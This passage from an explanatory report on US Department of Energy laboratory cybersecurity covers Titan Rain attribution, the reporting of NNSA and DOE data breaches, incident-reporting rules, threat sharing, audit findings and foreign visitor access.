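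Later accounts often go further and name Unit 61398, an army unit in Shanghai. Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) made the unit well known by linking it to a group that had broken into 141 organisations. Mandiant watched the group use HTran from 614 IP addresses, 613 of them in four blocks in Shanghai. In 97 percent of 1,905 remote sessions, the intruder's keyboard was set to simplified Chinese. One hacker connected with the group gave his location as the district where the unit is based. An intruder could fake any one of these signs, but faking all of them for years would be much harder.

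Very little of that evidence about APT1 applies to Titan Rain. The earliest APT1 break-in that Mandiant observed was in 2006, after Titan Rain had become public. Carpenter's trail led to Guangdong, more than 1,000 kilometres from Shanghai. Mandiant's list of other names for APT1 includes Shady RAT as a possible but unconfirmed match and does not mention Titan Rain. Mandiant also counted more than 20 groups like APT1 in China.

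The Council on Foreign Relations' *Titan Rain* lists only China as the suspected sponsor, though people who name the unit sometimes cite it. Saporito and Lewis mention Guangdong and the three routers but no unit. According to Threatpost's *Titan Rain*, the individuals responsible remained a mystery.

There is no good public evidence that Unit 61398 carried out Titan Rain, though it remains possible. One of the APT1 hackers was already active in October 2004, and someone in Shanghai could have used routers in Guangdong.

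### Who may follow an intruder

By Carpenter's account, his managers at Sandia refused to let him enter other people's computers and refused to warn the other victims.

Refusing to trace intruders by hacking into foreign computers was defensible. US law prohibited Americans from doing so, whatever their intentions, and the owner of a computer used as a relay may be another victim. An amateur pursuit can also alert the intruders and ruin an official investigation. The FBI was wary of freelancers for this reason, and because some might be criminals themselves.

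The best argument for pursuing the intruders is that doing so revealed things Sandia could not have learned from its own network. Carpenter said his earlier back-hacking had helped Sandia defend itself, and the stolen files showed that the intruders had also stolen from other organisations, some of which might not have known. This is a reason for somebody to follow the trail, but not necessarily an employee of the laboratory.

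The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, made an exception for lawfully authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but a contractor that runs a laboratory is neither kind of agency. The FBI needed high-level approval from the Justice Department and from diplomats to enter foreign computers. A former official told Time that the military had more freedom, under a protocol called "preparation of the battlefield". Carpenter's FBI contacts praised his work, but within a couple of weeks they asked him to stop while they sought more authorisation.

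Getting approval was slow compared with an attack that took half an hour, and Carpenter complained that the FBI never asked him for the passwords that would have let it continue the trace from the Guangdong router. His frustration is understandable, but a laboratory can't fix slow approvals by letting its analysts break into computers abroad.

Keeping quiet about the other victims is much harder to defend. A laboratory can legally save the malware, addresses and logs from its own machines, watch an intruder there for a limited time, and give the results to the FBI. Sandia's records might have included the address of a relay in South Korea, and the FBI could have asked the authorities there for help. A similar request to China would have been less likely to work, because China was not cooperating with the investigation.

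Analysts also need to know in advance what they may do. Sandia had told its staff to retrieve attackers' tools and, by Carpenter's account, had accepted his reports of entering computers in Brazil and China. But it fired him after a similar investigation led him to files stolen from another victim. A written policy could have limited analysts to Sandia's own machines and named the person who would pass evidence about other victims to the FBI.

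## Reporting breaches and sharing warnings between laboratories

Shawn Carpenter went outside Sandia to warn the other victims he had found. Government officials can also fail to pass on news of a breach to each other and to the victims. In 2005, NNSA's counterintelligence staff learned that an intruder had taken a file with the names and Social Security numbers of 1,502 people who worked for the agency. The Energy Secretary and the victims did not find out until June 2006, although DOE had run a centre for collecting incident reports since 1989.

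### The list from Albuquerque

The file came from an unclassified computer at an NNSA service centre in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Linton Brooks, who ran NNSA, described it at a congressional hearing on June 9, 2006, which the House Committee on Energy and Commerce published as *Cyber Security Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2006). Besides names and numbers, the file held codes for each person's employer and security clearance level. Most of the people listed worked for contractors. Brooks thought it was a routine list of people whose clearances were due for an update.

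Brooks stressed that the Albuquerque file had no home addresses or health records. But it covered people in the nuclear weapons complex and gave their clearance levels, so it would have been more useful to a foreign intelligence service than the visitor list that intruders went after at Oak Ridge two years later.

Accounts differ on when the theft happened. CBS News' *Energy Dept. Personnel Data Stolen* dates the break-in to September 2005. Route Fifty's *Energy ups security efforts after loss of employee data* (2006) cites an Albuquerque Journal report that the theft happened in June 2004 and that a DOE team discovered it in August or September 2005, after noticing an unusual data transmission. CBS News may have confused the date of the theft with the date of its discovery. If the earlier date is right, the people on the stolen list did not learn of the theft for two years.

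### Who knew, and when

| Who | When they learned of the stolen file |
|---|---|
| NNSA's counterintelligence director | By late September 2005 |
| Linton Brooks, head of NNSA | Late September 2005 |
| Thomas Pyke, DOE's chief information officer | June 7, 2006 |
| David Garman, under secretary for energy, science and environment | June 7, 2006 |
| Samuel Bodman, Energy Secretary | About June 7, 2006 |
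| The House subcommittee overseeing DOE | June 8, 2006 |
| The 1,502 people on the list | From June 9, 2006 |

More people heard about the intrusion than about the theft. Pyke joined DOE in November 2005 and soon received a briefing on the attacks, but nobody told him about the stolen file. Brooks said that Bodman had also known about the incident but not about what the intruders took.

### Why the news stopped

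Secrecy caused part of the delay. Brooks told the subcommittee that "the CIO builds the wall," referring to the chief information officer, but DOE treated actual breaches as a counterintelligence matter. Brooks said there was a reason for not telling the victims, but would give it only in closed session. One plausible reason is that warning 1,500 people would have alerted intruders whom investigators were still watching. That could justify delaying notice to the victims for a while, but it doesn't explain why Secretary Bodman didn't know, since Brooks confirmed that Bodman was cleared to see everything Brooks could.

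When Representative Bart Stupak asked who should have told the Secretary about the breach, Brooks said this wasn't as clear as it should have been. He didn't know who should have told the committee either, and said there were no formal rules on when to notify employees whose records had been stolen. Stupak noted that the Department of Veterans Affairs had recently taken about three weeks to tell Congress about a breach affecting 26.5 million people.

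The split between DOE and NNSA made this worse. Each had its own counterintelligence office, and Brooks said each seemed to have assumed the other had told the Secretary. Pyke was responsible for cybersecurity across the department but agreed that he couldn't give Brooks orders.

Joe Barton, the Republican who chaired the full committee, called the explanation about the two offices "hogwash" because Brooks met Secretary Bodman or his deputy almost every day. Confusion between the offices can explain why no formal report reached Bodman, but not why Brooks failed to mention the theft in eight months of meetings. Brooks conceded that he should have made sure Bodman knew.

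### The inquiry and its consequences

Bodman asked the Inspector General to investigate on the day of the hearing. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Special Inquiry Report Relating to the Department of Energy's Response* (2006) is classified, but a public summary came out in July. Investigators interviewed 46 people, some of whom remembered key events differently. None recalled giving Bodman or his deputy the details before June. The investigators called DOE's handling of the matter "largely dysfunctional".

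The summary supports both Brooks and Barton. It blames confusion over authority and the divided structure of DOE and NNSA, but also questionable decisions by managers and a failure to follow up. Brooks took full responsibility for not making sure that Bodman and the victims knew, but the Inspector General identified seven other senior officials who shared some of it. DOE also took a long time to assess what the intrusion had exposed. One of the six recommendations was to make sure that DOE's managers fully understood decisions by other agencies that affected the department. This suggests that another agency played some part in the delay, though the summary doesn't say so.

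In *Statement by Secretary Bodman on Receiving DOE's Inspector General's Special Inquiry Report*, Bodman (2006) apologised to the 1,502 people and set a September 30 deadline for carrying out all six recommendations. He also ordered NNSA to set up a system for reporting serious incidents to the Secretary, the chief information officer and Congress.

At the hearing, Barton said he would recommend removing Brooks, by five o'clock that afternoon if possible, but Brooks stayed until early 2007. POGO quoted an Associated Press report that Brooks had been reprimanded in June 2006 over the theft. In his July statement, Bodman mentioned a reprimand for a senior employee but didn't name anyone. By the time Brooks left, police had found classified documents in the Los Alamos archivist's trailer, so the data theft was only part of the reason for his departure.

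DOE soon weakened its reporting rules. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General reported in 2008 that DOE had replaced its detailed incident manual with looser guidance in April 2007, nine months after the inquiry. The deputy secretary had required staff to notify senior officials of significant incidents, but the new guidance set up no formal way to do so. It also dropped the requirement to report certain incidents to the Inspector General and to counterintelligence. DOE had skipped its usual review, in which those offices could have objected. It later adopted a detailed manual again, but kept it for little more than two years, until May 2011.

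### The response centres

DOE set up its first response centre, the Computer Incident Advisory Capability (CIAC), at Livermore in 1989. CIAC collected and archived incident reports from the whole department, warned sites about software flaws and helped preserve evidence. It cost about $6.8 million in fiscal 2006.

NNSA founded its own Information Assurance Response Center in June 2000 to protect a planned classified network. The network was delayed, so the centre began monitoring NNSA's sites instead, which duplicated some of CIAC's work. According to the 2008 audit, CIAC's staff often had to go through NNSA's centre to ask for details missing from a report, instead of contacting the sites directly, even though many NNSA organisations shared networks with the rest of DOE. After one sophisticated attack, analysts at different sites formed an informal group to work out a response, which suggests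 that the official channels were inadequate.

A joint centre, the DOE Cyber Incident Response Capability, opened in October 2008, but NNSA kept its own centre. After a severe incident in 2011, senior officials agreed to bring NNSA into the joint centre's successor, the Joint Cybersecurity Coordination Center, by that September, but they missed the deadline. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General found in 2012 that the new centre still had no project plan, no budget and no agreement on who would do what. NNSA thought its own monitoring could expand to cover all of DOE, but DOE officials doubted it.

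The centre is now called the Integrated Joint Cybersecurity Coordination Center, or iJC3. The Department of Energy's *Integrated Joint Cybersecurity Coordination Center (iJC3)* defines the centre's scope as the whole department, including NNSA and the laboratories, as well as the energy sector. The centre operates around the clock, according to the department's *Office of the Chief Information Officer*. In 2007, CIAC staffed its hotline only during weekday office hours and paged an analyst at other times.

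Under a 2024 Department of Energy order, sites can send iJC3 suspicious files for automated analysis. iJC3 also manages a shared service that stops computers from looking up known malicious web addresses, and it can send help to a site that a serious incident has overwhelmed.

Under the order, reports about classified systems go to NNSA's separate centre, which still exists, and reports about most other incidents go to iJC3. Two centres can work if everyone knows which one to call, but in 2006 Brooks couldn't say who was supposed to call whom.

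### What happens to an incident report

A report from a laboratory now goes through roughly these stages:

1. An employee who notices something suspicious reports it immediately, and the laboratory's security team works out what happened.
2. The laboratory reports the incident to iJC3. Berkeley Lab, for example, has described this as a duty under its contract.
3. DOE notifies CISA within one hour.
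4. If the incident counts as "major", DOE also tells the White House budget office within an hour and Congress within seven days.

The 2024 order leaves the laboratory's own deadline to iJC3's procedures. The order appears to be still in force, since Fermilab lists it among its contract requirements in a table with entries up to August 2026. The most detailed public deadlines are older. CIAC (2007) set them according to how much harm an incident could do:

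| Type of incident | Limited harm | Serious harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful, such as an intruder taking over a machine | 4 hours | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Attempted, such as persistent probing | 1 week | 48 hours | 24 hours |

Incidents that might involve personal data had a separate reporting deadline of 45 minutes from discovery. Since May 2007, federal agencies had been required to report such incidents to the government's central response team within an hour, so the 45-minute rule left CIAC about 15 minutes to forward the report.

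The deadlines in the table started only once a site had decided that an incident had occurred. Sites had 24 hours for that first investigation, and if they needed longer, they had to send a preliminary report within 26 hours. A laboratory could therefore spend most of a day deciding and still meet a one-hour deadline.

The federal deadline has a similar gap. Under CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, the one-hour deadline starts when an agency's top-level security team or information technology department identifies the incident. If iJC3 is that team for DOE, a laboratory could wait three weeks to tell iJC3 about a breach and DOE could still meet the deadline. CISA does tell agencies to send their best estimates and correct them later, so missing details don't justify a delay.

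The budget office introduced the one-hour rule for major incidents in a December 2021 memorandum, JD Supra reported. Agencies must tell Congress within seven days of identifying an incident as major, according to CISA. An incident can count as major if it will probably cause demonstrable harm to national security. Officials could argue either way about whether the theft of a list of 1,502 names and clearance levels in Albuquerque met that test, so the seven-day rule alone might not have brought the theft to Congress any sooner.

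Starting in February 2004, CIAC also required a monthly email from every site that had nothing to report. Without these emails, the department couldn't distinguish a site with no incidents from one that had stopped reporting. The rule also made a named person state in writing that nothing had happened.

### Late and missing reports

Sites often missed reporting deadlines. In the 2012 audit, the Inspector General checked 223 reported incidents at seven sites and found that the sites had reported 91 of them (41 percent) late. Ten of the incidents involved personal data, and some of these were reported up to 15 hours late.

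The same audit also found that sites did not report 31 of 148 incidents to the department. If both rates applied everywhere, about 79 percent of incidents reached the department, 59 percent of those on time, so fewer than half of all incidents were reported on time. This is a rough estimate because the auditors drew the two figures from different sets of incidents.

Some reports were missing because sites made a reasonable mistake about encrypted devices. The rules covered every lost or stolen device that held sensitive data, but these sites did not report encrypted ones because they saw no risk. They may have been right that the data was safe, but the department still needs to know whether devices are disappearing from several laboratories at once and whether the encryption was on.

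Many of the reports that did arrive lacked the date of the incident or the number of machines affected. The joint centre also caused delays and errors. It learned of one compromised system in October 2011, but law enforcement did not hear of it until December. When the Savannah River Site in South Carolina reported an incident, the centre misstated its severity to investigators, who need such details to decide whether to open a case.

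At the 2006 hearing, Representative Greg Walden said the Inspector General's office had told the subcommittee that as many as half of DOE's incidents never reached law enforcement. Pyke believed reporting had improved since then but couldn't give a figure, because "it is hard to know what you don't know." He also thought some staff kept quiet because they saw a stigma in reporting. Baker and Hamilton had found a similar fear at Los Alamos in 2000. Tighter deadlines don't reduce this fear and may increase it, since an employee who has already missed a one-hour deadline has a new reason to say nothing.

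### Sharing warnings by machine

A prompt report can help other laboratories more than the one that sends it, which has already been breached. The phishing emails of 2007 reached several laboratories within weeks of each other, and intruders were inside both Pacific Northwest and Jefferson in June 2011. In such cases, a timely warning from one site can help the next.

Automated sharing removes most of the delay in passing warnings between laboratories. Suppose an analyst at one laboratory finds a malicious program that contacts a particular internet address. The laboratory's software puts the address into a standard format, adds a note on what the address is used for and how sure the analyst is of this, and sends it to a central server. The server passes it on to the other laboratories. Their firewalls can block the address within minutes, and their software can search old logs to see whether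 any of their machines have contacted it. With email, somebody at each laboratory would have to read the warning and type in the address.

Argonne's Cyber Fed Model exchanges warnings between machines. The Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP) offers power companies a related service. Sensors at the edge of a company's network send data about its traffic to analysts at Pacific Northwest, who compare it with what the government knows about foreign intruders and send back warnings. A power company couldn't do this comparison itself, because some of the government's information is classified. However, sensors at the edge of a network don't detect an intruder moving between machines inside it. NNSA gave this as its reason for installing its own sensors when DOE already had some outside the laboratories' firewalls.

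DOE also exchanges warnings with the rest of the government. In 2024 Federal News Network reported that iJC3 passes information about threats to the chief information officer's staff, who use it to update their intrusion detection. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy Took Actions Necessary to Implement the Cybersecurity Information* (2026) found that DOE kept sending and receiving automated warnings throughout 2023 and 2024. The office judged DOE's sharing policies sufficient, including those for removing personal information, and made no recommendations.

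That is evidence that laboratories were sharing warnings, but not that the warnings stopped anyone. A better measure would be how many intrusions a laboratory blocked or discovered because of another's warning. In one such case, during the Ivanti attacks of 2024, an organisation recognised the intrusion from clues that two earlier victims had supplied. But those clues came from people who had investigated the attacks, and a list of addresses might not have been enough.

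DOE officials told the evaluators that the number of warnings was wearing people out, although the evaluators found no sign that this had reduced sharing. If a laboratory received 10,000 suspicious addresses a day, for example, and an analyst spent one minute on each, the checking would take 167 hours, or the full working day of about 21 people. If the laboratory instead blocked them all automatically and 1 percent were harmless, it would wrongly cut off 100 addresses a day. At an open-science laboratory, one of them could belong to a university whose researchers were in the middle of an experiment.

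The sensible compromise is to automatically block only the addresses that the sender is nearly sure are malicious, and to have analysts look at a small share of the rest. Old entries should also expire, because intruders such as QTFY rent machines and can replace them. An address that was dangerous in March may belong to an innocent business by June. Descriptions of how intruders behave, such as which accounts they target, stay useful for longer, but a firewall can't use them to block traffic.

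Automated warnings also make it easier to share some information from a secret investigation. A laboratory can send out a network address without saying which machine contacted it, what the intruders took or who they might be. In 2005, NNSA could perhaps have warned other sites in this way without mentioning the stolen file, though someone would still have had to tell Bodman and the 1,502 people on the list.

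## Auditing laboratory cybersecurity

Audits supplement reports of detected attacks by looking for weaknesses that intruders could use next. DOE's auditors have found much the same weaknesses for well over a decade, such as missing patches, poorly managed access rights and software its maker no longer supports. In July 2013, intruders exploited such weaknesses at DOE headquarters and copied personal data on about 104,000 people.

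### Who examines the laboratories

The DOE Office of Inspector General audits most regularly, because the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 requires a yearly independent evaluation of DOE's unclassified cybersecurity. Its fiscal 2024 evaluation covered 29 locations, including headquarters offices and field sites. Auditors scanned servers and workstations for known flaws, checked who had access to sensitive applications, and retested weaknesses from earlier years. They chose the systems by judgement, so the results may not represent the whole department.

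At six of the locations, the accounting firm KPMG also scored security on 37 questions, including some about phishing-resistant login. A site that has written policies but doesn't follow them consistently scores 2 out of 5. A score of 4 counts as effective, and to reach it a site must follow its policies consistently and measure how well they work.

The Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Inspector General also investigates individual breaches, as it did after the theft of NNSA personnel data that came to light in 2006. GAO takes up subjects that Congress asks about and can examine classified systems, as it did at Los Alamos. DOE's Office of Enterprise Assessments has an Office of Cyber Assessments, whose results the Inspector General uses.

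An attack team, often called a red team, tests security by trying, with managers' permission, to break in and move through the network as an intruder would. A scan can show that a server lacks a patch, but an attack team can show whether an intruder could use that server to reach research data and whether anyone would notice. The ethical hackers who got into Fermilab in 2021 did something similar on a small scale. An attack team that finds one way in may miss others, so laboratories need scans as well. The Inspector General's auditors do a little of both. In 2024 they tried some methods of attack to see whether intruders could exploit flaws, but did not test every possibility.

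### How a finding opens and closes

A weakness goes through roughly these stages:

1. Auditors find it and confirm it with staff at the site.
2. They issue a finding with one or more recommendations, and the site's managers agree or disagree.
3. The site fixes the weakness.
4. Auditors check the fix and close the recommendation.

Auditors can keep a finding open even if the site disagrees with it. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses Identified With the Department of Energy’s Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2026) reports that managers at two sites rejected four of the 79 new recommendations in fiscal 2024, and that managers at two locations rejected nine the next year. The auditors kept those findings open, saying their tests supported them. In fiscal 2024, three sites asked the auditors not to retest old weaknesses because the fixes were not finished.

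The DOE Office of Inspector General leaves site names and technical details out of its public reports, and sometimes withholds a whole document, such as *The Department of Energy’s Unclassified Cybersecurity Program for Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). This is sensible, since a list of unpatched servers would help intruders. But outsiders can't tell whether a repeated weakness is at a laboratory with a supercomputer or in a small office, and no laboratory has to explain its weaknesses in public.

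### The yearly evaluations since 2010

The evaluations for 2010, 2011 and 2012 all described weaknesses in access controls, web applications and the handling of known flaws. By 2017, DOE had fixed 13 of the 16 weaknesses from the year before, and the other three were in the same areas, according to Defense Daily's *Inspector General Report*. *Inspector General Reviews DOE’s Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (Martin, 2018) reported weaknesses in these areas again the next year.

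The more recent evaluations include counts of recommendations. In 2021, sites closed 27 of the 35 recommendations left over from the previous evaluation, or 77 percent. The following years were mostly worse. The count of 35 new recommendations for 2022 comes from FCW's *Energy Department's cybersecurity program features critical weaknesses, report says* (2023), and the other figures come from the Inspector General.

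| Fiscal year | Earlier recommendations closed | New recommendations | Unclosed earlier ones as a share of the year's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 23 of 61 (38%) | 35 | 52% |
| 2023 | 45 of 73 (62%) | 39 | 42% |
| 2024 | 19 of 63 (30%) | 79 | 36% |

The share of old recommendations, shown in the last column, fell in 2024 because auditors made twice as many new ones. Sites closed a smaller proportion of recommendations that year than in any of the other three, so the drop isn't evidence of improvement. For fiscal 2025, the Inspector General reported findings rather than recommendations, and 13 of 33 (39 percent) were repeats. One finding can contain several recommendations, so that figure isn't directly comparable.

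The rise in new recommendations doesn't prove that security got worse, because auditors usually find more problems when they look in more places. The 2024 total includes recommendations from separate reviews of ransomware defences, a regional power agency's transmission systems and a system for tracking security clearances. Still, 120 recommendations were open at the end of that year, and DOE was clearly not closing them as fast as auditors issued them.

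### What auditors keep finding

The 2024 evaluation has a concrete case for each of the common weaknesses.

At one site, auditors found over 510 flaws from missing updates in 2023 and 660 a year later. The total rose mostly because they tested 18 servers instead of 15, but the average also rose, from about 34 flaws per server to 37, and the share of servers with such flaws went from 67 to 94 percent.

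**Unsupported software.** At another location, 58 of the 62 workstations tested ran software that no longer received security fixes.

Access control was weak at two sites. One site had web servers and five shared folders that let people open directories of sensitive information without logging in. It also had nine multifunction devices, such as combined printers and scanners, that still used factory-set credentials. At the other site, administrators could read details they didn't need from individual employees' security files.

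Officials at one location kept five separate lists of a single system's components, and eight of the listed components weren't there. In the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy’s Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026), KPMG found that the department as a whole also lacked a complete inventory of its information systems, including those that hold personal data.

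Some findings concern weaknesses that could let an intruder spread and steal data. Four sites had firewall rules that were too loose, and none of them reviewed its rules periodically. One of the four had 66 rules that were too broad or gave unnecessary access to an application. KPMG scored six sites and found none effective at preventing exfiltration, though four kept good inventories of their systems and three handled incidents effectively.

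### The theft of July 2013

DOE built its employee database, DOEInfo, in 1994. Over time it became the main store of personal data on current and former employees, their dependents and many contractors. Users reached it through a web gateway called the Management Information System, where they could log in from anywhere on the internet with only a username and password, a weaker check than employees had to pass to read their email.

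The DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's July 2013 Cyber Security Breach* (2013) reconstructs the breach from more than 35 interviews and the forensic data.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2011 and January 2012 | Intruders breach the gateway twice, apparently without taking personal data |
| July 2012 | The maker of the gateway's software ends core support for DOE's version |
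| January 2013 | The maker identifies the flaw that the intruders later use |
| March and April 2013 | DOE's scans find flaws in the software, and DOE buys an upgrade |
| July 2 | A developer notices odd log entries, and an official finds that someone is repeatedly trying to get into the server |
| July 24 | Intruders break into the server |
| July 25 | The server runs out of disk space, and staff delete the largest unneeded file |
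| July 26 | The intruders run more than 600 database queries and copy the data out |
| August 8 | DOE discovers the theft and takes the gateway offline |

After the January 2012 breach, a director in the chief financial officer's office warned several officials that the gateway was open to the internet, but it stayed open. The upgrade had been in testing since June 2013 and was late because of problems with a connected system.

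Staff had their last chance to stop the theft when the server's disk filled up. The server normally had plenty of room, but they didn't investigate the cause. They assumed the largest file was the output of a forensic tool and deleted it. Investigators suspected that the intruders had filled the disk while trying to take data. If so, the staff unknowingly cleared space for the intruders a day before the theft succeeded.

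The chief information officer's staff and the chief financial officer's staff each thought the other office was responsible for patching the gateway. One senior official in the information office didn't know the database existed. Officials there also said they couldn't switch off a dangerous system against its owner's wishes, and that belief, correct or not, was enough to leave the gateway running. The investigators confirmed that the office had no such power on the headquarters network, although they wrote in their summary that they couldn't tell whether the lack of authority was always real or sometimes only perceived.

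In its first memo, DOE put the number of victims at 14,000, according to Dark Reading's *Department Of Energy Cyberattack*, and it later raised this to 53,000. The Inspector General's staff then found as many as 150,000 different nine-digit numbers in the forensic data. DOE said many were not Social Security numbers and settled on a count of 104,179 people in October. The intruders also took some bank account numbers, records of disabilities, and employees' password-reset questions and answers.

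The department expected to spend about $1.6 million on credit monitoring and a call centre. It also gave affected federal employees up to four hours of leave to protect their accounts, which the Inspector General valued at $2.1 million. The upgrade had cost about $4,200, excluding the labour of testing and installing it, and the investigators were confident that the total with labour was far below the cost of the breach. A year later, Nartker (2014), in *No Sign of Misuse of Data Following 2013 DOE Cyber Security Breach*, reported that DOE would extend the credit monitoring for another year.

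None of the 354 stolen tables with Social Security numbers was encrypted. The financial officer's staff argued that encryption would not have stopped this attack, and the Inspector General accepted that they might be right. The intruders had unlimited access to the database, which would probably have decrypted the data for them. Disconnecting the gateway from the internet would have been much more effective. DOE did this after the theft, when it rebuilt the gateway in ten days and reconnected it only to the internal network.

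Managers accepted all eight recommendations. By late October, they had archived or deleted 152 tables that contained Social Security numbers, and they promised a written procedure by March 2014 for shutting down vulnerable systems. The Inspector General had warned about the general problem behind the theft, criticising DOE's handling of known flaws in every yearly evaluation for the previous nine years, but the auditors had not predicted an attack on this particular system.

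### GAO's work on NNSA

GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022) covers NNSA and the seven contractors that run its eight laboratories and production sites. GAO compared their documents with six basic practices for managing risk, such as assigning responsibilities, assessing threats and planning continuous monitoring. For ordinary computing, which includes supercomputers, NNSA fully followed four of the six practices, and the contractors as a group fully followed three.

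Security was much worse for "operational technology", the computerised equipment that controls physical processes. NNSA had not fully adopted any of the practices for it. Officials estimated that the sites had over 200,000 of these devices, about 46,000 of them at the Kansas City plant. Control engineers often manage the devices, which may lack passwords, encryption or error logs. Some devices test classified weapon parts, and NNSA uses the results to judge whether weapons are reliable. An intruder who altered the readings could therefore do serious harm without stealing anything.

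NNSA began a programme to protect this equipment in 2018. Three years later, officials said the programme was still in its "inception" phase and lacked money, but they had never written the business case that normally supports a budget request. They told GAO they hoped its report would help them get more funding.

GAO also found that NNSA's contractors disagreed about whether they had to check their subcontractors' security. NNSA's rules required it, but the contractors running Los Alamos, Kansas City and the Nevada test site said their contracts did not oblige them to monitor subcontractors. In May 2021, a ransomware gang attacked Sol Oriens, a subcontractor to one of NNSA's contractors, and published invoices for NNSA contracts, according to media reports that GAO cited.

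The sites gave different explanations for their oversight of subcontractors' cybersecurity. Kansas City's representatives said that NNSA controlled their budget tightly and that they concentrated on protecting NNSA's own systems. Los Alamos asked subcontractors for security plans and followed up with interviews, but said it could not afford to check everyone and gave priority to those with access to classified networks or sensitive information. Nevada said its subcontractors had to do sensitive work on the site's own computers. That would be a good safeguard because it keeps the data off subcontractors' machines, but the site gave GAO no documents showing that NNSA had accepted it. Sandia and Livermore said they monitored subcontractors or were setting up a process to do so.

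NNSA agreed with all nine of GAO's recommendations but was slow to carry them out. In May 2023, GAO said NNSA had not fully implemented any of them. NNSA was still trying to inventory the systems in weapons and manufacturing equipment, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2023). By July 2024, GAO had closed three of the recommendations. NNSA had written the missing business case and a strategy for computers inside weapons, and had explicitly told contractors that they must check subcontractors' compliance.

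The other six depended at least partly on NNSA revising its cybersecurity directive, which it had last issued in 2017 and was supposed to review every three years. The agency promised the new version for April 2023, then October 2023, then the end of 2024.

### Why the same weaknesses come back

Audits keep finding unpatched machines partly because software constantly needs new patches. Suppose a site keeps 99 percent of its machines fully up to date and auditors test 60 at random. The chance that they find at least one unpatched machine is 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45 percent. If the site keeps only 95 percent up to date, the chance rises to about 95 percent. Even a fairly careful site will therefore often get a finding, fix those machines and get another finding the next year. But this can't explain why 58 of 62 workstations at one location ran unsupported software.

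Audit results also depend on paperwork. GAO marked down Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia partly because their security plans did not define the duties of one official's deputy, though defining them would hardly slow an intruder. The Inspector General criticised four sites in 2024 because 82 of their 101 systems still followed an outdated edition of the federal security standard. The sites said they lacked resources or had more urgent weaknesses to fix, and in some cases they may have been right to fix those first. Even a site that followed the current edition perfectly could be breached through a zero-day vulnerability.

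Many of the repeated audit findings come from scans that detect real flaws, so the criticism that audits focus on paperwork is only partly right. In 2013, intruders used attack methods commonly available on the internet to exploit a flaw that DOE could have fixed. The best remedy is probably to keep the scans but judge sites more by simulated attacks, using measures such as how far the testers got and how long it took anyone to notice them.

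Old equipment is a good explanation for cybersecurity problems at NNSA's factories, where some test machines are one of a kind. It is a weaker explanation for those in offices, although old systems also stay in use there longer than planned. At one site, officials last authorised a system in 2014. They started to renew the authorisation in 2017 but did not finish, partly because they had decided to retire the system, which was still running in 2024.

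There is little public evidence that exceptions for research cause many of the repeat findings. Scientists sometimes need old software to run an instrument, but the cases from 2024 mostly involve printers, workstations and administrative applications. The causes included patching tools that didn't work properly at two sites and a block of network addresses that one site had accidentally left out of its scans.

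Incentives matter more. Someone who delays an update avoids immediate disruption, while a breach mostly harms other people. Before the 2013 theft, the financial officer's staff resisted a thorough scan of the database partly because it might slow the system. Officials in the information office said other offices often told them not to install security tools that would make employees' work harder.

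Unclear responsibility is the best-documented cause. In 2013, two offices each left the patching to the other. In 2024, auditors found workstations without updates at a site where two organisations had also each left the work to the other. According to MeriTalk, the Inspector General was still asking DOE for clearer lines of authority in a report on the department's management challenges for fiscal 2026. Naming one person who must patch each system, and one who may switch it off, costs almost nothing compared with replacing old equipment.

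KPMG found in 2026 that many of DOE's cybersecurity terms for contractors and subcontractors were out of date, and DOE accepted all 11 of its recommendations. That August, DOE also loosened some of its general rules for the laboratories. It said in *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) that the changes preserve strong oversight and give scientists more time for research. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), senior Democrats Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray asked the Inspector General to examine whether the 46 revised and four cancelled directives weaken federal oversight of contractors. They were mainly worried about safety and costs, and did not mention cybersecurity.

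## Securing laboratories that are open to visitors and run by contractors

DOE could fix many of the weaknesses that auditors keep finding by naming one person to patch each machine. The laboratories are also hard to secure because they let in thousands of outside scientists, many of them foreign, and because contractors run nearly all the laboratories. DOE could end either arrangement, but Oak Ridge would be a very different laboratory without outside users, as would Los Alamos if civil servants staffed it.

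### How many foreign scientists have access

In fiscal 2023, about 40,000 foreign citizens had permission to use laboratory sites, information or technology. Over 8,000 of them came from China and Russia, according to Senate Intelligence Committee figures in the Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026). Most newer figures cover only China. A letter from Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee quotes DOE's data for fiscal 2025 (Office of Senator Lee, 2026).

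| Period | Country | Number | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 to August 2024 | China | 28,028 | Visitors or visits |
| September 2021 to August 2024 | Russia | 1,608 | Visitors or visits |
| September 2021 to August 2024 | Iran | 304 | Visitors or visits |
| Fiscal 2024 | China | About 3,200 | People approved, without permanent residents |
| Fiscal 2025 | China | About 1,900 | Short visits |
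| Fiscal 2025 | China | About 1,300 | Long research assignments |
| Fiscal 2025 | China | About 2,100 | Employees |
| Fiscal 2025 | China | Over 5,000 | Uses of research facilities, in person or remote |

The three-year figures come from Senator Joni Ernst's office, and the Free Beacon describes them both as counts of people and as counts of trips. The 2024 figure comes from a letter on Senator Cotton's website. According to the letter, as quoted in the Washington Times (2026), that figure excludes permanent residents, who could number in the hundreds or thousands.

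Adding these numbers could count the same scientist more than once, because one person may visit, take up an assignment and log in remotely in the same year. But the visits and assignments for 2025 total 3,200, the same as the approvals for 2024. If the two years' figures cover the same kinds of access, the number of Chinese visitors barely changed.

### How a laboratory vets a visitor

Suppose a physicist at a Chinese university wants to spend a year at an open-science laboratory. The Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), an order from March, sets the rules. DOE treats China as a "country of risk". The stricter rules apply to anyone who was born there, is a citizen or works for an organisation based there, except US citizens. The request goes through roughly these steps:

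1. A laboratory employee who understands the work agrees to act as host. The host can't come from a country of risk.
2. The laboratory records what technology and which areas the physicist will use, for how long, and which DOE programme benefits.
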